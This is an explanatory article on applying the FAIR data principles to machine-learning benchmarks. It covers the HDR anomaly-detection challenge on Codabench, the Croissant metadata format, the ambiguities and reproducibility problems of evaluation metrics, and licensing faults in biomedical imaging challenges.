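# Applying the FAIR principles to machine-learning benchmarks and challenges

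## What the FAIR principles ask, and what an evaluation consists of

The FAIR principles are guidelines for making research data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable by both people and computer programs. A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed task, with data, a metric and a scoring procedure, on which researchers compare models. A challenge, or competition, is a benchmark with rules, deadlines, submissions and a ranking. The wording of the principles fits datasets best, but a benchmark also contains code, a software environment, instructions and a record of scores. Since about 2019, several groups have tried to work out what FAIR practice means for those other parts.

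The FAIR principles began at a workshop in Leiden on 13–16 January 2014. The Lorentz Center's announcement, *Jointly designing a data FAIRPORT*, used an airport as a metaphor for a place where researchers could look after, trade and route data. The participants drafted the principles, and a working group at FORCE11, a community interested in the future of scholarly publishing, refined them. Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016) first formally published them in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*.

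The principles' emphasis on machines set them apart from similar initiatives of the time. Wilkinson and colleagues call a digital object "machine-actionable" if it carries enough structured information for a program to handle it without human help. Given an unfamiliar object, the program should be able to identify its type, determine whether it suits the current task, check whether the licence and other conditions permit its use, and then act accordingly. Objects can be machine-actionable to different degrees. The principles prescribe no technology or file format, so they are not a standard, and a publisher can adopt them one at a time.

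### The fifteen sub-principles

The four letters cover fifteen numbered items, which GO FAIR's *FAIR Principles* lists in full. Most apply to both the data and its metadata, which is structured information about the data such as its author, version, licence and format.

For findability, the publisher gives data and metadata a globally unique and persistent identifier (F1), describes the data with rich metadata (F2), includes the data's identifier in the metadata so that the two stay linked (F3), and registers both in a searchable resource (F4). The usual persistent identifier is a DOI, which still leads to the right place after a file has moved. TIB's *The FAIR Data Principles* (2017), a guide from a German science library, ranks F1 as arguably the most important item because the others are hard to meet without it. If a benchmark's maintainers correct forty wrong labels between two releases,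 "accuracy on the test set" becomes ambiguous, and a separate DOI for each release lets a paper state which one it used.

Under the accessibility principles, anyone who holds the identifier should be able to retrieve the object through a standardised communications protocol (A1). The protocol should be open, free and implementable by anyone (A1.1), and it should allow for authentication and authorisation where necessary (A1.2). A benchmark can therefore restrict access to its test data. *Building Machine Learning Challenges for Anomaly Detection in Science* (Campolongo, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge in which participants download the training set but can only run their programs against the test set through the competition platform. The metadata should remain available after the data are gone (A2). The repository software Dataverse, for example, keeps metadata public when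 a depositor restricts or removes a dataset, so a reader of an old paper can still learn what a withdrawn test contained.

Interoperability means that the data work with other data and with software. The publisher represents the information in a formal, shared and widely applicable language (I1), uses vocabularies that themselves follow the FAIR principles (I2), and includes qualified references to other data (I3), meaning links that state the relation between two objects. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a metadata format for evaluations. Its sample file for MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, specifies the required output as a single letter from A to D, so a program that wasn't written for MMLU can check whether a model's output has the right form. A second file, with one model's results, links to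 the first with a relation that means "is based on".

To be reusable, a dataset should have a description with many accurate and relevant attributes (R1), including a clear licence (R1.1), detailed provenance (R1.2) and conformity with the field's standards (R1.3). A team building a new benchmark from existing photographs of skin lesions, for example, needs a licence that permits redistribution. It also needs to know who labelled the photographs and which hospitals took them, since otherwise patients in the training data may reappear in the test set.

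### Neither open nor unbiased

FAIR data need not be open, although people often read the term that way. *Cloudy, increasingly FAIR*, a 2017 paper by several of the original authors, objects to that reading and explains the A as "accessible under well defined conditions". It accepts personal privacy, national security and competitiveness as possible reasons for keeping data closed. FAIR data do require clear conditions of access and reuse, including a licence, preferably a machine-readable one. By this measure, a restricted medical dataset with a public description and a documented application procedure does better than an archive file that anyone can download from a web page but that has no licence or description.

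The same authors nevertheless hold that data are most FAIR when they are open. This view suits ordinary research data better than hidden test sets. Organisers keep a test set hidden so that nobody can fit a model to it, and publishing the answers would make it useless. For a hidden test set, good FAIR practice means describing the data fully and stating how a model can be run against them.

The acronym also has nothing to do with fairness in the sense of equal treatment. The Research Data Alliance's *FAIR for Machine Learning (FAIR4ML) Case Statement*, the founding document of a group within an international body for data sharing, lists guidance on the difference between FAIR and unbiased machine learning among its planned outputs. A face-recognition test set with a DOI, a licence and rich metadata may still consist almost entirely of light-skinned faces. The metadata would help a careful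 reader notice the imbalance but would not correct the scores.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is everything used to produce a score. Its parts differ in kind, and each missing part creates a different obstacle for an outsider trying to check a result.

| Part | What it is | What a stranger cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | Instructions: what goes in, what must come out, what the rules forbid | Know which problem to solve |
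| Training data | Examples for fitting a model; some benchmarks supply none | Rebuild the model, or look for overlap with the test |
| Public test set | Items that anyone may download, often with answers | Run the test locally |
| Hidden test set | Items or answers that the organisers withhold | Tell skill from memorised answers |
| Metric | The formula that turns outputs into a number | Know what the number measures |
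| Scoring code | The program that reads outputs and applies the metric | Settle cases the formula leaves open, such as a blank answer |
| Software environment | Operating system, libraries and their versions | Run the code, or get the same numbers from it |
| Submissions | What participants hand in: outputs, a trained model or code | Score an entry again |
| Leaderboard | The ranking of submissions | Place a new result among earlier ones |
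| Results | Scores, ideally with the output on each test item | Find where two runs diverge |

An evaluation harness often combines several of these parts. It is software that feeds test items to a model, collects the outputs and computes the scores. Developers can package the harness and the libraries it needs in a container, a software environment that runs in much the same way on different machines.

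MMLU shows how little of this a dataset supplies. Suppose that the file of questions has a DOI, a licence, a formal schema and full provenance, and that a paper reports an accuracy of 25.9% for a small model, the figure in the sample file of Benjelloun and colleagues. (Guessing among four letters would give about 25%.) To reproduce that result, someone who downloads the questions and runs the same model also has to know whether the prompt contained worked examples and which ones, how the instructions were worded, and what the sampling settings were, which control how random the model's choice of words is.

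Scoring involves just as many choices. If a model writes "The answer is B" and the code accepts only a bare letter, a correct answer counts as wrong. The average also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in one subject and 450 of 900 in another. The mean of the two subject scores, 90% and 50%, is 70%, but pooling all the questions gives 540 right out of 1,000, or 54%. Either number could be labelled "overall average accuracy". Because these choices are part of the evaluation, even a perfectly FAIR dataset can leave all of them undocumented.

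Such gaps are common. Benjelloun and colleagues attribute irreproducible evaluations to missing details like these, leaked test cases, and software environments that change over time. They cite a 2021 systematic review by Belz and colleagues in which only 14% of repeated scores matched the originals exactly. A score that differs in the last decimal need not discredit the claim behind it, but small differences matter when they decide a ranking. *A comprehensive and trustworthy benchmark of AI methods for change detection* (2026), which compares methods for spotting changes in satellite imagery, cites earlier work showing that a substantial share of reported benchmark improvements lies within the variation that randomness alone produces, which a single run per model cannot reveal.

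### From data to software, models and evaluations

Wilkinson and colleagues wanted the principles to cover the algorithms, tools and workflows behind the data as well. Early attempts to do this came from individual fields. *Exploring Reproducibility and FAIR Principles in Data Science Using Ecological Niche Modeling* (2019) applies the principles to an entire computational experiment and links what the experimenter records to the level of reproducibility that others can achieve. *Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020) sets out questions that a pipeline's metadata should answer, including which hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) and library versions a run used, how many training runs took place, and how the samples are divided into training, validation and test sets. Both focus on the record of the experiment, which is where the MMLU example fails.

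Software got its own version of the principles in 2022. Barker, Chue Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing the FAIR Principles for research software*, explain that the original text did not carry over directly because software executes, consists of many components, and keeps changing after release. *Making Biomedical Research Software FAIR* counts seventeen items in the new version. It adds distinct identifiers for components (F1.1) and versions (F1.2), and it splits the R in two. Software should be usable, meaning that it runs, and reusable, meaning that others can understand it, modify it or build it into something else. For a benchmark, F1.2 makes it possible to report a score with the exact release of the scoring code that produced it.

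Barker and colleagues count only software created during research or for a research purpose as research software. This includes scoring scripts but excludes operating systems and general-purpose numerical libraries, although a change in either can change a score. Another new item, R2, partly covers this gap by calling for references to the other software on which a program depends.

AI models raised a further difficulty, since a model is neither quite data nor quite software. Duarte, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR AI Models in High Energy Physics*, define a model as its architecture together with a given set of parameters, and they adapt the software principles to it. They hold that a model can be FAIR only if its training dataset is FAIR, because the dataset is part of the model's provenance. They then rebuilt an existing neural network, which identifies Higgs bosons decaying to two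 bottom quarks, to meet these principles. The proposal covers only trained models that researchers use to make predictions. They consider full reproducibility, which would require every detail of data preparation, training and hardware, a higher standard than FAIR and perhaps not always attainable.

The Research Data Alliance accepted the FAIR4ML interest group, a general forum, in September 2022 after about two years of preparation, according to its *Updates and feedback on the FAIR4ML IG activities*. The group had one task force for the machine-learning lifecycle and another for metadata. It took up metadata because, as *Research Data Alliance FAIR4ML a vocabulary to describe AI models* explains, descriptions of models mostly sit in readme files, tables and articles, where programs cannot easily use them. In June 2024, Castro, Garijo and colleagues released a first draft of the *FAIR4ML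 Metadata Schema*, which extends schema.org, a shared vocabulary for structured data on the web. In its founding document, the group also promised guidance on benchmark datasets.

Work on making evaluations themselves FAIR came last. In *FAIR for AI* (2023), Huerta, Blaiszik and colleagues already list a FAIR Surrogate Benchmarks Initiative, which logs models, datasets and the machines' power use, but they also complain of a lack of simple guidelines and consistent measures of success. The European metadata standard for machine-learning catalogues, MLDCAT-AP, added an element for benchmarks in February 2025, according to its release notes on Interoperable Europe. In March 2025, the anomaly-detection challenge of Campolongo and colleagues extended the requirement to be FAIR to the challenge code, the software environment and the metadata. Work on the data continues. *From FAIR to AI-FAIR Metadata-First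 Infrastructure for AI-Enabled Science* (2026) offers a checklist that separates structural metadata, such as formats and variables, from scientific metadata, which cover how the observations were produced and what they mean. Without the scientific metadata, a reader may be unable to judge whether a test set suits the task, even if its structural metadata are flawless.

### Two senses of reproducibility

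There are two different ways to check a score. Benjelloun and colleagues define technical replication as running the original code in an identical environment. Conceptual reproducibility means verifying the claim through an independent implementation written from a specification. A container supports technical replication, but conceptual reproducibility depends on a description complete enough for a stranger, or now an AI coding agent, to write the program from scratch.

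Benjelloun and colleagues favour the independent implementation. They argue that old environments are hard to restore, which pushes researchers towards a few ageing harnesses. A claim that holds up in a second implementation has also passed a harder test. The argument is reasonable, but a failed reimplementation is harder to interpret than a failed rerun. In the example of the two subjects above, rerunning the original code gives 54% again, and would do so even if the code contained a mistake. A new program, written from a description that does not specify how to average, may give 70%. The stranger learns from the discrepancy that the description is incomplete, but learns nothing about the model. Finding the cause requires the original code, so an evaluation that aims at conceptual reproducibility still has reason to preserve it.

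Neither check has to produce identical numbers. Duarte and colleagues point out that the order of arithmetic operations, their precision and the way a program divides work among processors can alter a model's output, sometimes substantially, even on the same hardware. They therefore count a result as reproduced when it is statistically consistent over a large sample, and they allow individual predictions to differ within a specified tolerance. Someone has to choose that tolerance for a benchmark, and if it is wider than the gap between two leaderboard entries, a successful reproduction does not confirm their ranking.

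## One challenge made FAIR from end to end

The anomaly-detection challenge of Campolongo and colleagues is a worked example of applying the FAIR principles to a whole competition. It came out of Harnessing the Data Revolution (HDR), a US National Science Foundation programme that funds five institutes to bring AI into other sciences. All five prepared datasets, and the organisers kept three that the same kinds of algorithm could handle. More than 600 teams took part, building models to pick out anomalies, which here are rare cases that do not fit known patterns, such as a gravitational wave from an unmodelled source. The competition ran until 31 January 2025, and the winners received awards that March in Philadelphia, according to HDR ML Challenge's *Anomaly Detection in Scientific Domains AAAI Workshop* (2025).

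### Three tasks and three subsets of data

The first task uses recordings from the two LIGO detectors in the United States, which register gravitational waves, tiny stretchings of space caused by events such as black-hole mergers. Each sample lasts 50 milliseconds and holds 200 measurements from each detector. A real wave appears in both detectors, whereas local noise usually disturbs only one. In the second task, participants search butterfly photographs for hybrids, the offspring of two different subspecies. In the third, they use satellite maps of the North Atlantic to predict on which days the sea rose above a flooding threshold at 12 stations on the US East Coast.

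The organisers divided the data for each task into three subsets. The training set is public. Models can reach the testing set only through the competition platform, and their results on it determine the leaderboard scores during the competition. The organisers use the challenge set only for the final scoring that decides the winner. They determined the right answers for the withheld data from information that participants lacked: DNA for the butterflies, local water-level sensors for the floods, and simulated signals they had added to real detector noise.

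In the butterfly task, the withheld data are also harder than the training data. Ruan, Fang and colleagues, who entered the competition, count 2,001 ordinary butterflies and 91 hybrids in the training set (*Anomaly Detection for Hybrid Butterfly Subspecies via Probability Filtering*, 2025). All the training hybrids come from a single pair of subspecies, while the test set adds hybrids of other pairs and hybrids from a second species whose wing patterns mimic those of the first. The photographs belong to a collection at the University of Cambridge, and the organisers replaced the subspecies names with numbers.

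Withholding two subsets guards against teams gradually fitting their models to the testing set. A team that submits repeatedly learns from each score which changes help on that set, even though it never sees the data. *DeepGrav*, by the winners Yan, Leung and colleagues (2025), reports that each team in the gravitational-wave task could submit up to 500 entries before the final and then a single model. The 272 teams made 2,478 submissions in total. Ruan and colleagues used the platform's scores to compare four versions of their method, which is a sensible way to develop a model but also fits it to the testing set. The winning gravitational-wave model scored 0.9708 on the testing set and 0.9832 on the challenge set, so there is no sign that its lead came from tuning to the leaderboard. However, because both subsets are withheld, nobody outside the organising team can recompute either score.

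### What Codabench supplied and what it lacked

The organisers ran the challenge on Codabench, a free, open-source platform for benchmarks. Organisers upload a benchmark as a "bundle", a zip file containing the tasks, documentation and leaderboard settings (Xu, Escalera and colleagues, *Codabench*, 2022). Each task has an ingestion program, which loads a participant's model, feeds it the input data and saves its predictions. A scoring program then compares those predictions with the correct answers, called the reference data, which the model cannot see. Both programs run in a Docker container that the organisers choose.

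Codabench participants can upload results computed on their own machines or code for the platform to run. Organisers who accept code can connect their own computers to the platform. For the HDR challenge, this meant that Codabench already kept the answers away from the models and gave every entry the same starting environment.

Campolongo and colleagues also required public code for the challenge itself, a base container with a public recipe, a list of the extra packages that each participant used, and a check that those packages were on an approved list of open-source software. The platform had none of this built in, so the organisers developed it themselves. The butterfly task had two objectives, one for each species, and setting them up as separate tasks in Codabench would have produced two leaderboards. The organisers therefore combined both objectives in one scoring program, according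 to *Harnessing the Data Revolution (HDR) Anomaly ML Challenge*, the code repository of Imageomics, the institute that ran this task.

Codabench has since become compatible with Croissant, a metadata format for machine-learning datasets, and anyone can now view leaderboards without logging in, according to its newsletter about 2025. Its users created 519 public competitions that year. Its predecessor, CodaLab, closed at the end of 2025 after 13 years, but organisers can move their old bundles to Codabench.

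### The rules, and what each one costs

All the code that runs the challenge is on GitHub, so outsiders can read how the scoring program works and organisers of other competitions can copy the setup. The butterfly repository has notes on what to change when copying it. The gravitational-wave repository, A3D3's *HDRchallenge*, carries the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse. The organisers have to keep the test data and answers out of the public version. The butterfly repository has no numbered releases, although principle F1.2 for research software calls for a separate identifier for each version. Someone who wants the exact scoring code behind a result must therefore search the history of changes.

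All three tasks share one base container, which includes TensorFlow and PyTorch for neural networks and NumPy for numerical work. Its recipe is public, so outsiders can build the same container instead of relying on a finished file. One set of library versions rarely suits hundreds of teams, so participants who need a newer version or an additional package must list it in a requirements file, and the platform installs it before running the model. Together, the container and this file describe the Python software behind an entry, as long as the listed versions remain available for download.

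Participants could use only packages that the organisers had reviewed and permitted, all of them open-source. Anyone could request an addition through a public GitHub page, which kept a record of each request. Campolongo and colleagues justify the list by reproducibility, since others can obtain open-source packages and run the entry again. Open-source packages are necessary for this, but they don't guarantee the same numbers on another machine. The reason given in the butterfly repository is security, which is also plausible because the organisers were running strangers' programs beside hidden test data. Participants had to wait for new packages to be approved and could not use commercial software.

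The submission format was equally strict. Each participant uploaded a zip file containing the trained weights, any configuration files and a program called model.py. The program had to define a class named Model, as Hünnefeld showed participants in *Introduction to Codabench*. The class needed one method to load the weights and another, called "predict", to take input data and return scores. With this format, one evaluation script can run any entry, and a later researcher can replace one team's model with another's without studying either. The format did require some packaging work from participants. A file path in the wrong form could stop a model from loading, and the organisers used introductory sessions to let people submit a dummy model first.

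The sea-level task was an exception. In *NSF HDR ML Hackathon 2024*, Cohen (2024) told participants to upload a spreadsheet file with one row for each day from 2014 to 2023 and a 0 or 1 for each station. Campolongo and colleagues do not mention this in their account of the submission rules. A file of predictions does not show how a team produced them, so the common container, package list and evaluation script cannot help anyone reproduce such an entry. Reproducing it depends entirely on what the team publishes afterwards.

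Submitted models ran at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), a supercomputing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. All models therefore ran on the same kind of hardware, and participants did not have to supply the computing power to run them on the test data. Campolongo and colleagues hoped that this would open the competition to more people. However, NERSC was used only for scoring. According to the slides *HDR ML Challenges* (2024), the organisers provided no computing power for training, though free sources existed elsewhere. Using NERSC also complicated the organisers' work and made participants depend on a shared service. At one hackathon, Cohen warned that the system would evaluate models only between 1 pm and 6 pm.

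After the competition, participants had to publish their training code, requirements and model weights in a documented GitHub repository. This rule matters most for reuse, because without it only the organisers would have the winning models, but it means that teams give up exclusive use of their methods. Teams that started from a pre-trained model had to choose an open-source one, which ruled out the strongest commercial models. Imageomics gave participants a sample repository to imitate and recommended adding a citation file so that others could credit the work.

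Both Yan and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues put their code on GitHub, but the rule has two weaknesses. An owner can rename or delete a GitHub repository, so its address is not a persistent identifier. Campolongo and colleagues describe a check on each entry's packages but none on the published repositories, so a team could meet the requirement with training code that no longer runs.

### How to compute the score, and how to get it wrong

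Campolongo and colleagues use the false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate as their metric, counting normal cases as positives and anomalies as negatives. In their formula, a higher score means that a case looks more normal. The organisers find the threshold that 90% of normal cases reach or exceed for gravitational waves, and 95% for the other two tasks. The false positive rate is the share of anomalies that also reach this threshold, so a lower number is better.

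Suppose a test set contains 1,000 normal butterflies and 100 hybrids, and Model A gives every butterfly a score between 0 and 1. The 950th-highest score among the normal butterflies is 0.30, so the threshold is 0.30. The model wrongly flags the 50 normal butterflies that score below it. Of the 100 hybrids, 20 score 0.30 or more, so the false positive rate is 20%. The model catches the other 80 hybrids.

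Many readers would expect the opposite convention, because in a medical test or a fraud detector the unusual case is the "positive" one. Someone who writes a new scoring program from the words "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" might therefore set the threshold so that the model catches 95 of the 100 hybrids, and then count the normal butterflies that it wrongly flags. Suppose that Model A flags 300 of the 1,000 at that threshold. Its score is now 30%. A second model can make the problem worse, as in this invented comparison:

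| Scoring method | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 95% of normal cases, count the anomalies that pass | 20 of 100 (20%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | A |
| Catch 95% of anomalies, count the normal cases flagged | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | B |

Both rows fit the same phrase but rank different models first. A reader couldn't spot the mistake from the scores alone, since 15% and 30% are both believable.

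Reimplementers can also get the direction of the scores wrong. Ruan and colleagues describe the output required for the butterfly task as an anomaly score, where a higher number means that a hybrid is more likely. The formula in the paper uses the opposite scale, so a program has to reverse the scores at some point. If a reimplementer leaves out that step, the threshold that 95% of normal butterflies reach is a very low anomaly score. Almost every hybrid exceeds it, so an excellent model appears to fail almost completely, which at least makes the error easy to notice.

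The same ambiguity affects a published result. Yan and colleagues report a true negative rate of 0.9832 for their winning model. They define this as the share of negative samples that the model identifies correctly, but do not say which class is negative. In training, they labelled background noise 0 and gravitational-wave signals 1, which suggests that noise is the negative class and that the model wrongly flags 1.68% of noise samples. Under the organisers' convention, anomalies are the negative class, so the model misses 1.68% of anomalies at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the noise. An hour of recording contains 72,000 windows of 50 milliseconds, so the model would raise about 1,200 false alarms an hour under the first reading and 7,200 under the second. The second reading is probably correct, because the organisers defined the competition's score, but readers cannot tell this from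 the winners' paper alone.

For the other two tasks, the metric in the paper does not fully describe what the organisers computed. The sea-level entries were zeros and ones, with no threshold to adjust, so the true positive rate could not be held at 95%. Elsewhere in the paper, Campolongo and colleagues say that average true and false positive rates and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, guide the assessment of that task.

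The butterfly leaderboard, as Ruan and colleagues reproduce it, shows four component scores and a combined score. An early version of their method equalled or beat a rival team on all four components, yet its combined score was 0.26 against the rival's 0.44. It is hard to see how a formula built from those four components could produce both combined scores. Either the combined score depends on something the table omits, or the table contains an error. Checking the scoring code would settle this, which is a strong argument for the organisers' decision to publish it.

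### The second edition

The second competition opened in autumn 2025 with a new theme, prediction outside the training distribution. Models had to work under conditions that their training data did not include, such as new places or seasons. HDR ML Challenge's *Scientific Modeling out of distribution (Scientific-Mood) ML Challenge* lists three new tasks and a combined one. In the first, participants predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys from earlier activity. In the second, they estimated how severe a drought was at a field site from photographs of ground beetles collected there. In the third, they forecast coastal floods.

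According to Ohio State University (2025), which hosted the launch, participants in the flood task received 70 years of sea-level data from 10 stations and had to forecast the number and dates of minor floods over 14 days. The organisers tested the forecasts at two other stations, which they kept hidden. This test is harder than the one in the first edition, which used the same stations in the training and test periods.

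Entries still ran in a shared container, with automatic checks and a list of approved packages. The announcement describes this route for every entry, which would close the gap left by the first edition's prediction files. The beetle task kept the earlier submission format, and Imageomics's sample repository included a script for evaluating a model locally before uploading it.

Scoring moved from NERSC to the National Research Platform, which offers a mixture of processors. Teams could submit up to 10 entries a day, which would allow 1,000 over 100 days, twice the total in the first gravitational-wave task, unless an overall limit also applied. Both changes made participation easier, but different processors can give slightly different outputs for the same model, and more entries give teams more chances to fit the testing set.

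The organisers also held some data back during the competition. Imageomics planned to add the missing information to its public beetle dataset afterwards, including smaller beetles that it had left out of the challenge. The development leaderboard was on Codabench and the final one was on the competition's own website, so anyone who wants the full record of the task has to know about both.

The competition offered $4,000 in cash prizes, and its closing date moved from 31 January to 22 February 2026, according to LTER Network's *Love Data Week Hackathon* (2026). The awards followed on 8 and 9 April at FARR, a workshop in Washington, D.C., on FAIR machine learning and reproducibility. FARR lists Nebiyeleul Yifru as the winner of the beetle task and Dony Darmawan Putra as the winner of the flood task. Tze-Hsiang Tang, of Schneider Electric Taiwan, won both the neural task and the overall prize.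 Two of the three winners came from institutions in Taiwan, which suggests that the competition reached well beyond the HDR institutes.

### What the organisers left open

Campolongo and colleagues suggest that future editions could extend the FAIR principles to model construction. Their system covers only what happens after a team uploads a trained model, and leaves the details of how the team built it to the team's own repository. For the winning gravitational-wave entry, for example, Yan and colleagues enlarged their training data by averaging randomly chosen groups of 3, 5 or 10 signals, until they had 300,000 samples of each type. They report that this raised accuracy on their own test split from 98.8% to 99.5%. They say in one place that they drew the groups from the training set and in another that they drew them from the entire dataset. If they used the entire dataset, some of their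 own test samples went into the training data, and the 99.5% is too high. The official score is unaffected, because the organisers computed it on data that the team never had. But anyone who rebuilds the model from the paper has to guess which version to follow.

The same entry shows another limit of scoring only finished models. The organisers wanted participants to train mainly on ordinary background noise, with the simulated signals as an aid, because a real search has to find signals that nobody has simulated. Yan and colleagues first ran the organisers' sample program, which works this way, and found that it separated signals from noise poorly. They then trained an ordinary classifier on equal amounts of noise and of each kind of simulated signal, which the rules allowed, and it won. The evaluation script could not have detected the difference in training, since it receives only a model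 and its predictions. Others can see this choice because the team described its training and published its code.

Yan and colleagues' tests of the sample program also show that public code allowed at least one kind of independent check. Outsiders have reused the data too. *A Lightweight Foundation Model for Collider Physics with Multi-Domain Adaptation* (2026) applies a model from particle physics to the gravitational-wave data of the first edition and to the flood and neural data of the second. The organisers intended this kind of reuse when they said they wanted the datasets to serve as future benchmarks.

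No outside group appears to have published a rerun of the winning entries themselves. The gravitational-wave winner's code is public, so an outsider could build the base container and run the model on the public data. To confirm the score of 0.9832, the outsider would also need the challenge set, or the organisers would have to score the model again. An outsider could also retrain the model from the published code and compare it with the original on public data. This would test the training, which the competition never checked.

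## Releasing test data that others may find and reuse

The organisers of the HDR challenge published their training data and withheld their test data. Anyone who releases a benchmark must likewise decide how to publish data so that others can find and lawfully reuse them, and how much to withhold so that the test remains valid. The most detailed evidence on publishing data comes from biomedical imaging, where 30 reviewers examined six years of challenges. The clearest example of the risk of publishing everything is SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark for which leading models could reproduce some of the answers from memory.

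### Choosing a repository

The repository determines which identifier a dataset gets and how much of its description the depositor has to write by hand. *Toward Enhanced Reusability* (Labou, Pennington and colleagues, 2024) compared eight repositories using records from December 2021. Generalist repositories such as Zenodo, Figshare and Harvard Dataverse, which accept data from any field, did well on persistent identifiers, citations and licences. Repositories built for machine learning were better at recording the type of task and the number of examples. Of the three in that group, the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository issued persistent identifiers, but Kaggle and OpenML did not. Kaggle also listed the licence of 32% of its datasets as unknown.

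These platforms have changed since 2021, and the comparison left out Hugging Face, now one of the main hosts for machine-learning data. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, allows authors to put a dataset on several platforms, and its 2026 hosting guidelines compare them on DOIs, access controls and size. Harvard Dataverse takes up to 1 TB per dataset but only 2.5 GB per file, Hugging Face takes 300 GB for a public dataset, and Kaggle and OpenML take 200 GB each. A sensible arrangement for an organiser is to deposit a reference copy where it receives a DOI and a second copy where practitioners usually load their data. The metadata should link the two, because one copy may be changed without the other.

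Depositors still have to fill in the description. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) examined 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face and found that only 12.9% listed a task and 10.2% a language. In a much narrower sample, *Systematic FAIRness Assessment of Open Voice Biomarker Datasets for Mental Health* (2025) gave datasets on GitHub high FAIR scores and those on Kaggle and Hugging Face markedly lower ones. GitHub is mainly a site for code, so the depositors' own documentation probably explains much of the high scores there.

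### What a Croissant file records

Croissant is the usual format for this description. *Croissant* (2024) introduced it to make datasets easier to discover, move between tools and reproduce. In its launch announcement, also titled *Croissant*, Google Research promised support from Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, and a search tool that finds Croissant datasets across the web. The format now belongs to MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. About 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata, according to MLCommons (2026).

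A Croissant file is a structured text file that accompanies the data and normally does not contain them. It gives general information such as the name, creator and licence, then lists the data files and describes the records and fields inside them. A program can use this description to load the data into a standard machine-learning framework without custom code. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), which defines version 1.1, requires a licence but only recommends a version number for the dataset. It makes checksums optional and accepts any web address in place of a DOI. A valid file can therefore lack the version number, checksums and DOI that a reader needs to identify the exact data behind an old score.

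An organiser assigns the version number, whereas a program computes the checksum from the file's contents, so any change to the file produces a different checksum. If an organiser corrects some labels and forgets to change the version, comparing checksums will reveal the change. Benchmarks that keep adding items need more care. MLCommons advises against a new version number when a live dataset merely gains new data, so two papers could both report scores on version 1.0 after testing on different items. In one of MLCommons's own examples, a collection of daily stock prices, the publisher writes each day's data to a separate file, once, and gives that file a checksum. A benchmark organiser can do the same with each batch of questions, and researchers can then name the batches they used.

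Croissant also has standard types for training, validation and test splits. In the example for COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, a rule extracts the split from each image's file path, so a program can download only the validation images. This records which split each image belongs to, but not how the split was chosen. A Croissant file for a medical dataset would be valid even if one patient's photographs appeared in both the training and test data. The organiser has to explain separately whether the data were split by photograph, patient or hospital, and should publish the list of items in each split instead of instructions for drawing them at random.

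In 2025, NeurIPS began requiring Croissant files for datasets in its Datasets and Benchmarks track (NeurIPS, *Instruction Guide*). *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) now also requires authors to describe the data's limitations, known biases, sensitive personal information, intended uses and social impact, to declare any synthetic data, and to list the source datasets and processing steps. Hosting platforms fill in only the core fields, so authors must add the rest. An invalid file or inaccessible data can lead to rejection before review.

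The rule does not require dataset hosting for benchmarks that consist of an executable environment, as many tests of AI agents do. If Croissant cannot handle a file type, NeurIPS accepts a description of the dataset and its files without the internal structure (*DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ*). *CroissantMiner* (2026) cites a conference survey in which 16% of authors reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting and generating the file. The usual tools start from a public upload, which was a problem for hospitals and other holders of restricted data. *Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a program that generates the file on the holder's own computer. It worked on MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records with 886 million rows.

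NeurIPS describes the Croissant file as the dataset's long-term record. It can serve that purpose only if the organiser stores it in a repository that keeps metadata after the data are removed, as Dataverse does. If the data are withdrawn, the organiser should add the date, the reason and a contact to the file, and keep the old version numbers and checksums. The file describes only the data, while Croissant Tasks, proposed by Benjelloun and colleagues, would describe the evaluation that uses them.

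### Six years of biomedical challenges

Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, measured how far organisers of biomedical image analysis challenges meet such expectations. They collected 249 challenges from 2018 to 2023, comprising 458 tasks (their methods section gives 241 challenges). They found candidates on three competition platforms, including Kaggle, and on the websites of the field's main conferences. Two of the 30 reviewers independently examined each challenge, and a senior reviewer resolved disagreements.

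Although 81% of the datasets were nominally public, many of them still restricted access: 38% required registration, 20% required the organisers' approval, and 9% limited access by country, period or event. Reinke and colleagues also graded each task from 0 to 5 on the scale of the (Re)usable Data Project, where 5 means that a clear licence permits unrestricted reuse and redistribution. The median was 3, which means that the licence is clear and standard but substantially limits reuse. The 46% of tasks that scored 2.5 or less had licences that were hard to find, ambiguous or in need of legal clarification. Only 41% of tasks used an unambiguous licence.

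Reinke and colleagues then looked for inconsistencies in the 398 tasks whose licensing information they could interpret, and found at least one in 80% of them. These inconsistencies varied widely in seriousness. The most common single inconsistency, at 33%, was compulsory registration under a restrictive licence, which they accept may be justified for medical data. The 38% of tasks with potentially non-compliant practices, such as contradictory licences or no licence, is a better measure of serious problems. In addition, 20% of tasks were "pseudo-open", meaning that the organisers presented the data as open but restricted them in practice. A task could fall into several categories.

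| Fault | Share of the 398 tasks | How an organiser can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate usage agreement beside the licence | 23% | Put all terms in one document, or state which one prevails |
| Different licences in different places | 20% | State the licence in the repository record and link to it everywhere else |
| A NoDerivatives clause | 18% | Choose a licence without one |
| No licence that a reader can find | 16% | Choose one before release and include its text |
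| Registration despite an open licence | 13% | Drop the registration, or choose a licence that fits it |
| A licence, but no data | 8% | Deposit the data outside the challenge website |
| Approval despite an open licence | 5% | Drop the approval, or use a restricted-access agreement |

Conflicting licences often arise because organisers state the terms separately in the conference proposal, on the website and in the paper. Only 40% of peer-reviewed challenges used the licence the conference chairs had approved. A user who finds "non-commercial" on the website and "attribution only" in the paper cannot tell which applies. Before release, organisers should compare every statement of the licence, including those on copies of the data hosted elsewhere.

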